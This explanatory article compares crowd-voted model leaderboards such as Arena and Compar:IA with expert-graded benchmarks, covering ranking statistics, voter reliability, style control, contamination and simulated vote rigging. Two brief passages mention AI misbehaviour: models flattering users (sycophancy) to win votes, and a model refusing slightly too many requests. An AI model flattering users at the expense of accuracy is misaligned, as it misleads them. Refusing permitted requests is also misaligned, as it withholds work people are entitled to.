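# Crowd-Voted Model Leaderboards and Expert-Graded Benchmarks: What They Reward, How They Are Gamed and How Long They Last

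## How votes and grades become rankings

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions, drafts documents and writes code. Dozens of companies and research groups release such models, and people choosing between them want to know which is best. A computer can grade tasks that have one right answer. But much of what people ask for, such as a letter of complaint or advice about a sore knee, has no answer key, so someone has to judge the result. Two kinds of ranking rely on such judgments. A crowd-voted leaderboard ranks models by the preferences of members of the public who compare their answers. An expert-graded benchmark is a test in which people qualified in the field judge the answers or write the criteria for judging them.

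The best-known crowd-voted leaderboard is Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses and model developers, so some of its customers have models in its rankings. In mid-November 2026 its public table listed more than 300 models.

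### One question, judged twice

In an invented example, someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, with lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. Answer A is long and warm, with headings and a bulleted list, and says the combination needs no special care. Answer B is two plain paragraphs and warns that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys. Both answers suggest paracetamol as an alternative.

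On Arena, the person who asks the question also judges the answers. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, the visitor votes, and only then do the models' names appear. Votes cast after that do not count towards the ranking. The visitor may well choose the correct answer, as the user does in an example from *Chatbot Arena*, a conference poster by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, where one answer misinterprets the question and the other is correct and well organised. But a visitor who asks about two drugs and knows nothing about either has little to go on except how the answers read.

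A specialist instead grades each answer separately against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. A pharmacist might allot 5 points for the warning about kidneys and blood pressure, 3 for naming a safer painkiller and 2 for asking about existing kidney disease, and deduct 2 for calling the combination harmless. Out of a possible 10, answer A gets 3 − 2 = 1 and answer B gets 5 + 3 = 8. The marks also record what each answer missed. A model's benchmark score is its average over a few hundred such questions.

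Writing criteria for every question and applying them takes labour. Many benchmarks use a model grader, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, to apply the criteria. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which tries to measure the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, used a small Google model to compare each AI system's work with an expert's, using a rubric that the tested systems were not given. In a consistency check, three model graders agreed with one another on only 72 to 77% of the comparisons, so the choice of grader can change a fair number of verdicts.

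Arena asks its visitors for a pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the platform's founding paper, that they chose this over a rubric because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard.

Later evidence supports that choice. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on models whose versions never changed. Besides choosing a winner or declaring a tie, voters could click "both are bad". Voters judged fourteen pairs of models often in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet during 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Voters had become harder to please without changing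 their view of which model was better, so absolute grades that people gave a year apart are hard to compare.

### From votes to scores

A pile of pairwise verdicts is not yet a ranking, because models face different opponents and some opponents are weak. Arena deals with this through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model gets one number, its Bradley-Terry score, fitted so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. For models A and B with scores R_A and R_B:

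P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 400 in the Elo formula sets the size of a point. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or about 91% wins (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Elo Uncovered*). With a lead of 100 points, the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), so it should win about 64% of the time. With a lead of 15 points, it should win about 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from a coin toss without thousands of votes.

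Arena calculates scores from votes by running the formula backwards. If there were only two models, and A had won 64 votes out of 100, the gap between their scores would be 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer searches for the scores that make the whole record of votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores matter, so the overall level is arbitrary. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chatbot Arena fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and set the other scores relative to it.

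Arena began with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo uses the same formula as Bradley-Terry but adjusts the ratings after every game, so recent games count more. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but works poorly for language models, since most stay fixed once released. In simulations, Boubdir and colleagues found that processing results in a single arbitrary order could give the weaker of two closely matched models the higher rating. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 announced the move to Bradley-Terry, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order.

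Researchers at the University of Michigan fed the same votes to four ranking methods and got different rankings. The new method, Bradley-Terry, did well only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, and a newcomer with few could look stronger than it was, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. LMArena's published ranking code includes a reweighting step for models with few votes.

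### What a place in the table is worth

If different people had visited Arena last month, every score would have been slightly different. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the score, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. More votes make the interval narrower. In Arena's mid-November table, a Google model led with 1526 ± 10, followed by another Google model with 1522 ± 5 and a Meta model with 1511 ± 6.

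Next to each model's place, Arena shows a "rank spread", the best and worst places consistent with the intervals. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The leader's spread ran from 1 to 3 and the third model's from 1 to 8. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap, so these two were tied.

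That rule is cautious. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 15-point gap between first and third has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the leader is probably better, though only by enough to win 52 times in 100. The 4-point gap between first and second is well within the noise. Further down, two models shared a score of 1485. The one with about 44,000 votes could have ranked anywhere from 13th to 34th, and the one with about 4,000 votes anywhere from 9th to 50th. Scores across the whole field are also closer than the ranks might suggest. The model in hundredth place had 1439 points, so by the formula the leader would beat it only about 62% of the time.

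Confidence intervals account for chance variation in the votes, but not for a biased sample of voters or an odd mix of questions. Huang and colleagues tested a related weakness by searching for the votes whose removal would change the rankings most. Dropping 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, and losing three random votes would almost never matter, but it shows how little evidence can separate first place from second. Rankings from MT-bench, in which experts compare answers to carefully prepared questions, were less sensitive to the removal of votes.

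### Experts can vote in pairs too

Experts vote as well as fill in rubrics. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people from the relevant occupation to rank unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by a human professional. The team works at OpenAI, which makes several of the models tested. Surge AI, which sells evaluation data, says in its launch post for the Antidote leaderboard that specialists judge the answers to everyday questions.

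The Bradley-Terry formula can be applied to expert preferences as well as public ones, and Huang and colleagues fitted it to both. The methods differ in the steps before the calculation.

| | Who judges | What they check | Time per judgment | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vote on Arena | Any visitor | Whatever matters to the visitor | Up to the visitor | The visitor |
| Second look at Arena votes by Chiang and colleagues | Graduate students at Berkeley | Facts, with a search engine | 3 to 5 minutes | Arena visitors |
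| GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in the occupation | Finished work, against the request and its source files | Over an hour | Professionals' own work |
| Antidote, by Surge AI | Specialists in the field | Citations, code, taste, candour | Up to hours | The raters' own past questions |

The last column matters because one model's lead over another can vary widely by topic, and a single overall score averages across topics in proportions that depend on who happens to be asking. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, on small samples of Arena prompts sorted by topic, with a model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. Under the formula, those win rates correspond to gaps of nearly 600 points and about 23 points.

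### Four ways a score can mislead

Judges may reward the wrong quality. In the ibuprofen example, a voter could easily prefer answer A because its headings look thorough and its reassurance is pleasant. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can also win votes. Some leaderboards try to remove the effect of presentation through style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates scores with length and formatting held constant. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a version that also adjusts for loading time. A rubric protects against the influence of presentation and flattery, but only to the extent that it includes the right criteria.

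A test also loses its value when its items, the individual questions, leak. A model is contaminated when test items or their answers are in its training data or within its reach during the test. It can then score well by recall. Organisers usually defend against contamination with hidden items, which they keep from developers and the public. Arena relies on a steady supply of new questions from its visitors. Chiang and colleagues gave the contamination of fixed tests as one reason for building a live platform.

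A developer can tune a model to the score without a leak. Optimisation against the benchmark means changing a model to raise its score without an equal gain in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A developer might train a model to give longer answers with more formatting. It might also test many versions in private and publish only the best result, which raises the published score without improving any model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) lists private testing, selective disclosure and uneven access to data among the known sources of distorted rankings.

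Finally, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Researchers have begun to track this with a saturation index. If every leading model gets 97 or 98 questions right out of 100, the remaining differences may come from chance or from faulty questions. Pairwise comparison can avoid this problem because the opponent can change. Patwardhan and colleagues chose a win rate against human professionals partly because, once models beat the professionals, a stronger model can replace them as the baseline.

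These problems need different remedies. Hiding the test items doesn't correct a judge's preference for bullet points, and a developer can still report the best of twenty attempts even when the judges are careful.

The risks to a benchmark also depend on what its organiser publishes. Releasing the items, meaning the questions with or without their answers, lets outsiders check the questions' quality and run the test themselves, but it risks contamination. Releasing each model's scores risks tuning, because a developer can change a model, look at the new score and keep whatever helped, without ever seeing a question. Hiding the items therefore only partly protects a test whose scores are widely watched. OpenAI released 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks and held back the rest. Arena publishes scores for hundreds of models. Arena says it also releases some of its visitors' prompts and votes as research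 data and shares conversations with the companies whose models it ranks.

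## Chatbot Arena: who votes and how reliable the votes are

Arena releases part of its voting data, so outsiders can check the votes for errors, bias and weak points. Most have used votes from 2023 and 2024, when LMSYS ran the platform as Chatbot Arena. The models in those votes are now old, but people still vote in the same basic way.

### From prompt to counted vote

Visitors can ask anything. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS chose not to suggest prompts because they wanted varied questions, and they expected free use of the models to attract people. Conversations are short, averaging 1.3 turns as of January 2024 (a turn is one message and the replies to it). Answers averaged about 270 tokens, or roughly 200 English words.

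Arena picks the two models for each comparison, which it calls a battle. Its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), require at least one of the two to be publicly available and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. The other battles can include an unreleased model under a codename, which lets developers test it privately. Most public models are equally likely to appear, but Arena may show new or leading models more often. It then reweights the votes so that the extra appearances do not distort the scores.

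The founding team also developed a more efficient way of choosing which models to pair, favouring pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. For the overall scores the reduction was small, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

The visitor can then choose "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting before voting. Of the 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in the log that Chen and colleagues used, about 64% were for one answer, 19% were ties and 17% were for "both are bad". After the vote and the reveal, the site draws a new pair of models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

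The platform leaves some votes out of the ranking. It drops conversations that mention a model's name or its maker, since the voter may then know which model wrote which answer. It also uses software to look for suspicious voters. The original method compares each of a person's choices with earlier votes on the same pairing and flags the person once the choices become too improbable. Chiang and colleagues tested it on 25 people who had typed nonsense or repeated the same prompt, and on 25 ordinary users. A strict setting flagged 13 of the first group and one ordinary user. A looser setting flagged 21 of the first group but also eight ordinary users. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added a new filter against statistically anomalous voters in September 2025.

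These filters can catch a bot or someone clicking at random, but they do not check whether the voter was right. Someone who reads both answers carefully and prefers the false one looks like a normal voter, and if most people make the same mistake, the voter who knows better looks unusual.

### Who votes

Arena's voters are unpaid and anonymous. The public vote log identifies them only by a scrambled code derived from their network address, so descriptions of them are mostly guesses. Chiang and colleagues expected hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. Arena's FAQ lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users". Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, wrote in *HUMAINE* (2025) that open platforms probably attract too many tech-savvy people, but did not measure this either.

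About 492,000 addresses produced the 1.8 million votes in the log, an average of fewer than four each. On the pairs of models that Chen and colleagues analysed, the most active 1% of addresses cast 22% of the votes, and only 6% of addresses were active over a month or more. Arena's voters are therefore a small group of regulars and a very large number of short-term visitors. They may also have become more international, since English accounted for 77% of conversations up to January 2024 but 57% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' sample, most of which date from later that year. By May 2025 the total had passed 3 million votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*.

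People visit Chatbot Arena partly because its models are free to use. LMArena also appeals to their wish to have a say by telling them that visitors' preferences have already influenced how companies train models and which ones they release. Neither motive gives voters much reason to check facts, although someone with a real problem does have a stake in getting a good answer.

The best evidence on whether it matters who votes comes from another leaderboard, HUMAINE. Prolific built it and has a commercial interest in showing that recruited panels work better than volunteers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how the company paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models. It recruited similar numbers from each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics. Participants chose their own topics and sent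 the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked an overall winner and judged four narrower qualities.

Rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences are due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have affected the political and ethnic rankings about as much as the age rankings.

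The top of the ranking was more stable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and on all four narrower qualities, and did especially well with older people. In an earlier write-up based on slightly fewer comparisons, *HUMAINE* described the differences between groups as too small to fundamentally change the top rankings. A model with a clear lead can be every group's favorite, but the order of the models behind it depends much more on who is asked.

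A single vote also doesn't show which qualities people liked. Petrova and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for reasoning and getting the task done but eighth for communication style. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Many conversations may have contained nothing by which to judge trust, ethics and safety.

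Preferences also differ among Arena's voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) calculates how often two groups of Arena voters prefer opposite models in the same pairing and finds substantial differences. Prolific can weight its participants' votes to match the census because it knows their ages, but Arena's public log contains no ages, so researchers working from it cannot do the same.

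### How often experts agree with the crowd

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge a random sample of 160 battles. The students, whom the paper calls experts, looked up facts and did not know which model had written which answer. Each battle in the sample was between GPT-4-Turbo, then the top-ranked model, and a weaker model, either Meta's Llama-2-13B or OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

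| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Judges compared | How often they agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

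The third column is the paper's evidence that the votes are of decent quality. The crowd agreed with an expert 73 to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90%. The experts disagreed mostly because the question had no right answer. The crowd's additional disagreements with experts came mostly from voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

The last column, which is not in the paper, makes the result look weaker. GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles, so two judges could agree often without reading anything. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked it at random at those rates would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 of cases, or about 75%. The crowd and the first expert agreed slightly less often than that. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the crowd agreed with both experts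 more often than chance would predict, and by a larger margin than the experts did with each other.

These baselines assume that every judgment named a winner, so they would change depending on how ties were handled. With only 160 battles, an agreement rate near 75% also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance could explain several of the differences in the table. The test doesn't establish how good an individual vote is.

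The crowd and the experts picked the same overall winner in both pairings, which gives some support to the ranking, but the crowd was less decisive. Converted with the Bradley-Terry formula, the crowd's votes put GPT-4-Turbo about 250 points ahead of Llama-2-13B, while the experts' judgments put it about 330 and 370 points ahead. Random mistakes have this effect because they narrow the gaps between models but rarely reverse a wide one. Mistakes that many voters share are more dangerous because more votes don't remove them. If most people find a confident tone convincing, that tone can decide the order of two closely matched models even after a million votes.

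Surge AI argues in an undated post that such mistakes dominate. It reports that it analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, voters preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. In another, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI blames long answers, heavy formatting and emojis for misleading voters.

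Surge sells expert grading, so it profits if customers lose faith in public votes. Its post also omits most of what a reader would need to interpret the number: how Surge chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew the vote results or the models' names, and how often they agreed with one another. The two examples show that voters can be badly wrong, but they are too few to show how often.

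The meaning of Surge's 52% disagreement rate depends most on how ties were treated. If all 500 votes named a winner, the rate would be slightly worse than tossing a coin. But about 36% of the votes in Chen and colleagues' log were ties or "both are bad". Suppose Surge's sample had the same mix and its judges always chose a winner. They would then disagree with all of that 36%. The other 16 points of disagreement would come from the 64% of votes that named a winner, so the judges would have agreed with three quarters of those, which is close to what Chiang and colleagues found. Surge's figure could therefore mean that Arena's votes are no better than chance, or that they are about as reliable as the founding paper reports.

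The post also says voters spend two seconds on an answer, but it gives no timing data. Its claim that there is "no quality control" overlooks the filters against bots and random clicking, though it is right that those filters do nothing about confident errors.

### Voters who become harder to please

Even an honest and careful voter may judge the same answer differently a year later. To investigate the rise in "both are bad" votes, Chen and colleagues followed 2,231 pairs of fixed models, either dated versions that companies publish as unchanging or open models whose files anyone can download. Any change over time in the verdicts on a pair therefore had to come from the voters, their questions or how the platform presented or ran the models.

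Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues then tested the other explanations:

- Harder questions could have produced the rise. Adjusting for language, coding, maths and seven markers of difficulty barely changed it, to 1.63 points a month. Among easy English questions with a single message it was still 1.30.
- Changes to the website could have nudged people towards the fourth button. Within the periods between changes to the page, the rise was between 1.03 and 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided the periods.
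- A different crowd could have arrived. Yet among addresses that voted over at least a month, the same address became harsher by 1.90 points a month.

Newcomers also became harsher over time. With each later month of arrival, a user's first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of models. These users had no recorded history on Arena, so their higher standards probably came from using AI elsewhere. Having just seen a strong model made no measurable difference to a user's next vote, which also suggests that expectations changed slowly.

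Meanwhile the models improved a great deal. Based on the platform's votes, a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical model from May 2023. Visitors' standards rose about as fast, so they still rejected both answers in 20.6% of all battles in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023.

The evidence has gaps. Several people can share one address, and the log contains no text, so questions may have become harder in ways the markers don't measure. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people demanded more or simply read more closely. Voters' choices between models were less steady in 2023, when there were few votes, and the stronger model's share of the decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points before levelling off. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether voters have kept getting harder to please.

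Arena's scores are easier to compare across years than absolute grades because they depend on which model wins. But a newer model's higher score means only that it has beaten its rivals more often, and its users may be no more satisfied than users of the leading model were two years earlier.

A fall in the share of decisive votes can also affect the scores somewhat. Suppose a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a tie, as Chen and colleagues did in their own ratings, and the stronger of two models wins two thirds of the decisive votes. If 70% of votes are decisive, the Bradley-Terry gap between the models is about 82 points. If the decisive share drops to 56%, roughly the size of the fall during 2024, the gap shrinks to about 65 points, even though neither model has changed and the stronger one still wins two thirds of the decisive votes.

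One remedy is to keep some old models in circulation as a reference. Of the 18 fixed models with the most votes over time, 17 appeared to be getting worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the trend they measured on other models' battles, the average decline fell to 0.19 points a month. Arena's rules make it somewhat harder to keep old models, since it may retire a model once its maker has a newer one or several competitors are both cheaper and better.

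### How few votes decide first place

In the vote-dropping study by Huang, Shen and colleagues, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. Both votes were losses for the second-place model, GPT-4-1106-preview, one to a model in 43rd place and one to a model in 45th. Without them, it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a slightly later version of the same OpenAI model. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

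Upsets matter this much because the Bradley-Terry model moves a score in proportion to how surprising a result is. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up (0.95 against 0.05). A careless vote in a battle between first and 45th place can therefore count for more than several considered votes between first and second.

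Huang, Shen and colleagues used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated every score, so the reversals they report are real. They ran the same check on other rankings:

| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
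| Chatbot Arena, model judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, for questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena, for building web pages | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The researchers suggest that MT-bench's ranking is less fragile because experts judged carefully prepared questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also ranked only six models, and its top two came from different companies rather than being two versions of the same product. The ranking of basketball teams is nearly as fragile as Arena's, even though nobody votes on who won a game. When two competitors are almost equal, a few results will decide their order, however good the judges are. Huang, Shen and colleagues also found that sensitivity depended on the gap between the scores.

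A randomly careless vote does less damage than one chosen to do the most harm, but there can be many more careless votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Deliberate manipulation

A high rank on Arena is worth money to a developer, which gives people a reason to cheat. Two teams estimated how many votes cheating would take, using simulations built from about 1.7 million past votes. Both warned the platform before publishing.

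The first team, Huang, Nasr and colleagues, worked with the platform on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), and three of its members had also written the founding paper. The team assumed an attacker who could usually identify the anonymous models and who voted only when the target model appeared. Because the platform chooses the models, the attacker had to start a great many conversations to get those votes.

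| Simulated change in a model's place | Votes cast | Conversations started |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Low-ranked models were easier to move because they had fewer votes. Moving a model near the top up one place took about 300 to 1,200 votes.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, exploited the way Bradley-Terry connects all the models' scores. A vote between two other models can shift the target model's position, so an attacker need not wait for the target to appear. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 added votes raised models ranked around 90th by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker used only battles that included the target. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and more realistic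 limits on what the attacker knew, the average gain was three to five places.

Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can be enough to raise a model's rank, but their main results use 20,000. They count every conversation as a vote, so their figures are comparable to those in the last column of the table above. Arena was recording about 5,800 votes a day in early August 2024, so 20,000 was more than three days of votes for the whole platform. That many extra votes would be hard to hide if they came quickly or from a few addresses.

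The platform already had some protection: bot detection, limits on each user's activity, and software that looks for malicious voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues report that it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that separates people from programs. In a reply included in their paper, Chatbot Arena said that as of January 2025 it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. It could have missed one, though, because a patient attacker who imitates ordinary voters is difficult to find.

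Other defences have drawbacks for honest users. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards votes against a strong favourite. Even at the filter's strictest setting, their best attacks still gained six or seven places instead of about ten, and such a filter would also discard genuine upsets. The platform could add random noise to its published scores, which made attackers easier to spot in tests by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, but more noise also puts more models in the wrong order on the public table. Requiring people to log in makes fake accounts more expensive, but people may use the site differently once they no longer feel anonymous.

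## Compar:IA and style control: how presentation affects votes

Arena introduced style control in August 2024 to separate voters' preference for long, heavily formatted answers from their view of the content. Much of the evidence on its effects comes instead from visitors to a French government website.

### A second crowd

Compar:IA is a public voting site run by France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate. It opened in October 2024 to collect prompts and preferences in French, which are scarce in public data. Voting works much as it does on Arena. The platform's own account, *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French.

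Compar:IA's visitors probably differ from Arena's. Many schools and universities use the site, and its team expected more than 1.5 million students in 2026 through Pix, a national programme for digital skills. But like Arena, it requires no account and pays nobody, so the team cannot say exactly who votes. A pattern that appears on both sites is therefore unlikely to be specific to one crowd or one language. It could still come from the similar way they present answers, as Compar:IA's first version reused Chatbot Arena's code.

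Compar:IA published its first ranking in November 2025. Mistral Medium 3.1 came first, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba, and the result drew significant criticism, according to aivancity's *Popularity, Bias, and Sovereignty*. Compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* describes the ranking as a record of users' subjective preferences, not of factual accuracy. Mistral's models format their answers heavily, so presentation might explain part of their success.

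### How style control works

Style control adds a term, S, to the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in presentation between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S)/400))

S = c_length × d_length + c_headers × d_headers + c_lists × d_lists + c_bold × d_bold

R_A and R_B are the models' scores, as before. Each d measures how much more of a feature answer A has than answer B, and each c is the number of points that feature is worth. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced the adjustment, calculates d by dividing the difference between the two answers by their total. A 20-token difference is therefore a third (20/60) for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only about 2% (20/1,020) for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then rescales each d so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much d typically varies between battles.

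A computer fits the c values and the scores together to the votes. S is zero when two answers have the same length and formatting, so the gap between two models' adjusted scores predicts how often one would beat the other if their answers matched in both.

In an invented example, models V and T meet 1,000 times, and length is the only feature in S. In 500 battles their answers are equally long, and V wins 54% of the time. In the other 500, V's answer is twice as long, and V wins 64% of the time. Overall V wins 59%, which gives it a lead of 63 points under ordinary Bradley-Terry. A 54% win rate corresponds to a lead of 28 points and a 64% win rate to a lead of 100, so style control reduces V's overall lead to 28 points and attributes the extra 72 points in the second set of battles to V's answers being twice as long.

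Voters may have mistaken V's padding for substance, or V's longer answers may have covered something that T left out. The calculation gives 28 points in both cases.

### How Arena's ranking moved

On Arena, length affected votes more than formatting did. In LMSYS's fit, an extra standard deviation of length added about 43 points, while lists, headers and bold text added 3 to 5 points each. When LMSYS left length out, lists appeared to add 19 points, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the fit attributed some of the effect of length to them.

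| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The high rank of GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, surprised people. The Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's battles, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed the rank partly to GPT-4o mini's distinctive lists and line breaks and partly to Claude's refusing slightly too many requests. Style control adjusts for the lists but not for the refusals.

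Adjusting for formatting moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length did, even though length had the larger effect on votes. How far a model moves also depends on how much its style differs from that of other models. A model whose answers are about average length loses little from the length adjustment, even if voters strongly prefer longer answers.

The size of the adjustment also depends on what people are asking for. In August 2025 LMArena made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores the default again on its web search leaderboard, because style affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat.

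### What 137,000 French votes show

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to 137,293 French votes, leaving out ties. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and the other two are at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. Because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, they measured only the text the voter had seen by then.

The formatting analysis covers 137,113 battles among 116 models. A fuller version adds length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, and covers the 127,092 battles with complete measurements. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. A rise of 11% turns even odds into a 52.6% chance of winning.

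| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (could be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

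Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. When headers are tested alone, their estimate includes the effects of the bold text and extra length that usually come with them. Lists lose nearly all their apparent effect. Bold text still has a clear effect, though it falls by almost half once length and language are included. These percentages are not comparable with LMSYS's points because Zilinskas and colleagues scaled the differences between answers in another way.

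Variety of vocabulary had the largest reliable effect on votes, though few readers would notice it. The researchers measured it by calculating the share of different words in every stretch of 50 words and averaging the results. This measure is almost unrelated to an answer's length. The effect was still about 12% when they ignored common function words and 13% when they ignored capitalised words, a rough way to remove names. Varied vocabulary could be a sign of better writing or of terms specific to the subject. Readability and average sentence length had little effect.

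Extra length helped short answers much more than long ones. Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 45%, compared with 6% among longer answers. This may be because short answers often left something out, but the same pattern would appear if voters simply liked longer answers and that preference weakened as length increased.

Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning the vote by 15.8% when people voted after a single message, but by only 3.1% when they had sent several. The effect of varied vocabulary fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. People who have seen more of a model may rely less on how its answers look. But visitors choose whether to continue a conversation, so the longer ones may differ in other ways.

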